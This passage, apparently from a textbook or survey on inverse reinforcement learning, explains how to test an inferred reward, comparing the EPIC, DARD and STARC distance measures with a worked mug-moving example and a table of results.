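### Testing an inferred reward

The most direct test of an inferred reward is to train a policy on it and measure how much true reward the policy loses. The best baseline is a policy that the same algorithm trained on the true reward, as in Fu and colleagues' test with the disabled ant. If the only baseline were an expert, the reinforcement learning algorithm could account for some of the gap. The test takes a lot of computation, and a good score in one environment may not carry over to another.

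Retraining in a changed environment is more demanding because the reward must stay fixed while the new policy trains from scratch, which rules out rewards like MPG's. PEMIRL's results in the altered maze are the clearest example of such retraining in this literature.

A third option is to compare the inferred and true rewards without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other does not work, because shaping can make equivalent rewards differ. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that first removes shaping and then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. EPIC also ignores a reward's scale and any added constant (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025).

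EPIC compares rewards on all combinations of a state, an action and a next state, including impossible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward can be inaccurate on combinations outside its training data. Its alternative, DARD, uses the environment's dynamics to avoid many of them.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also depend on the dynamics. One version works as follows:

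1. Choose any policy and compute its value function V under the reward.
2. Replace each reward by r − V(s) + γV(s′), averaged over the possible next states, to remove shaping.
3. Divide the results by their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares.
4. Do the same for the other reward and measure the ordinary distance between the two sets of numbers.

Suppose the mug can be on the left or the right, the robot can leave it there or move it to the other side, and γ = 0.5. The true reward is 1 whenever the mug ends a time step on the left, and otherwise 0. For step 1, we choose the policy that never moves the mug. Its value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 if the mug starts on the left and 0 if it starts on the right.

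Moving the mug from right to left then gets 1 − 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and moving it from left to right gets 0 − 2 + 0 = −2. Keeping it in place gets 0 on either side. Dividing by the overall size, √8, changes the nonzero values to 0.71 and −0.71. The table compares the true reward with three other rewards. Each list gives the values for keeping the mug on the left, moving it from the left, keeping it on the right and moving it from the right.

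| Reward | Original values | After steps 2 and 3 | Plain distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug ends on the left (true) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| True reward with shaping | −1, −4, 0, 3 | 0, −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 4.90 | 0 |
| Mug stays where it is | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, −0.71, 0, −0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Mug ends on the right | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

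The shaping uses a potential of 4 on the left and 0 on the right. By plain distance, the shaped reward is the furthest of the three from the true reward, although both lead to the same best policy. The STARC distance correctly treats these two as equivalent and puts the opposite reward furthest away.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss, relative to the range of possible returns. EPIC has no such guarantee. They also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, where the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC in the example.

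STARC is less precise in continuous environments, where most few-shot methods operate. On a simulated reaching task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, though it should have been zero. The estimated distance to the opposite reward was 1.71, so the ranking was still right. Skalse and colleagues think sampling noise inflated the estimates.

The distance also depends on the environment. A reward that encodes the old dynamics, like the one in the blocked corridor, can have a distance of zero before the wall appears and a large distance afterwards. The test therefore has to use the dynamics of the environment where the new policy will train.

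All these measurements require the true reward, which is known in simulations but not for human demonstrators. With people, a designer can hold back demonstrations from a second, sufficiently different environment and check whether they are close to optimal under the inferred reward. If the demonstrations from the original environment are also close to optimal under that reward, the condition in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem is met, though a few demonstrations can establish this only roughly.
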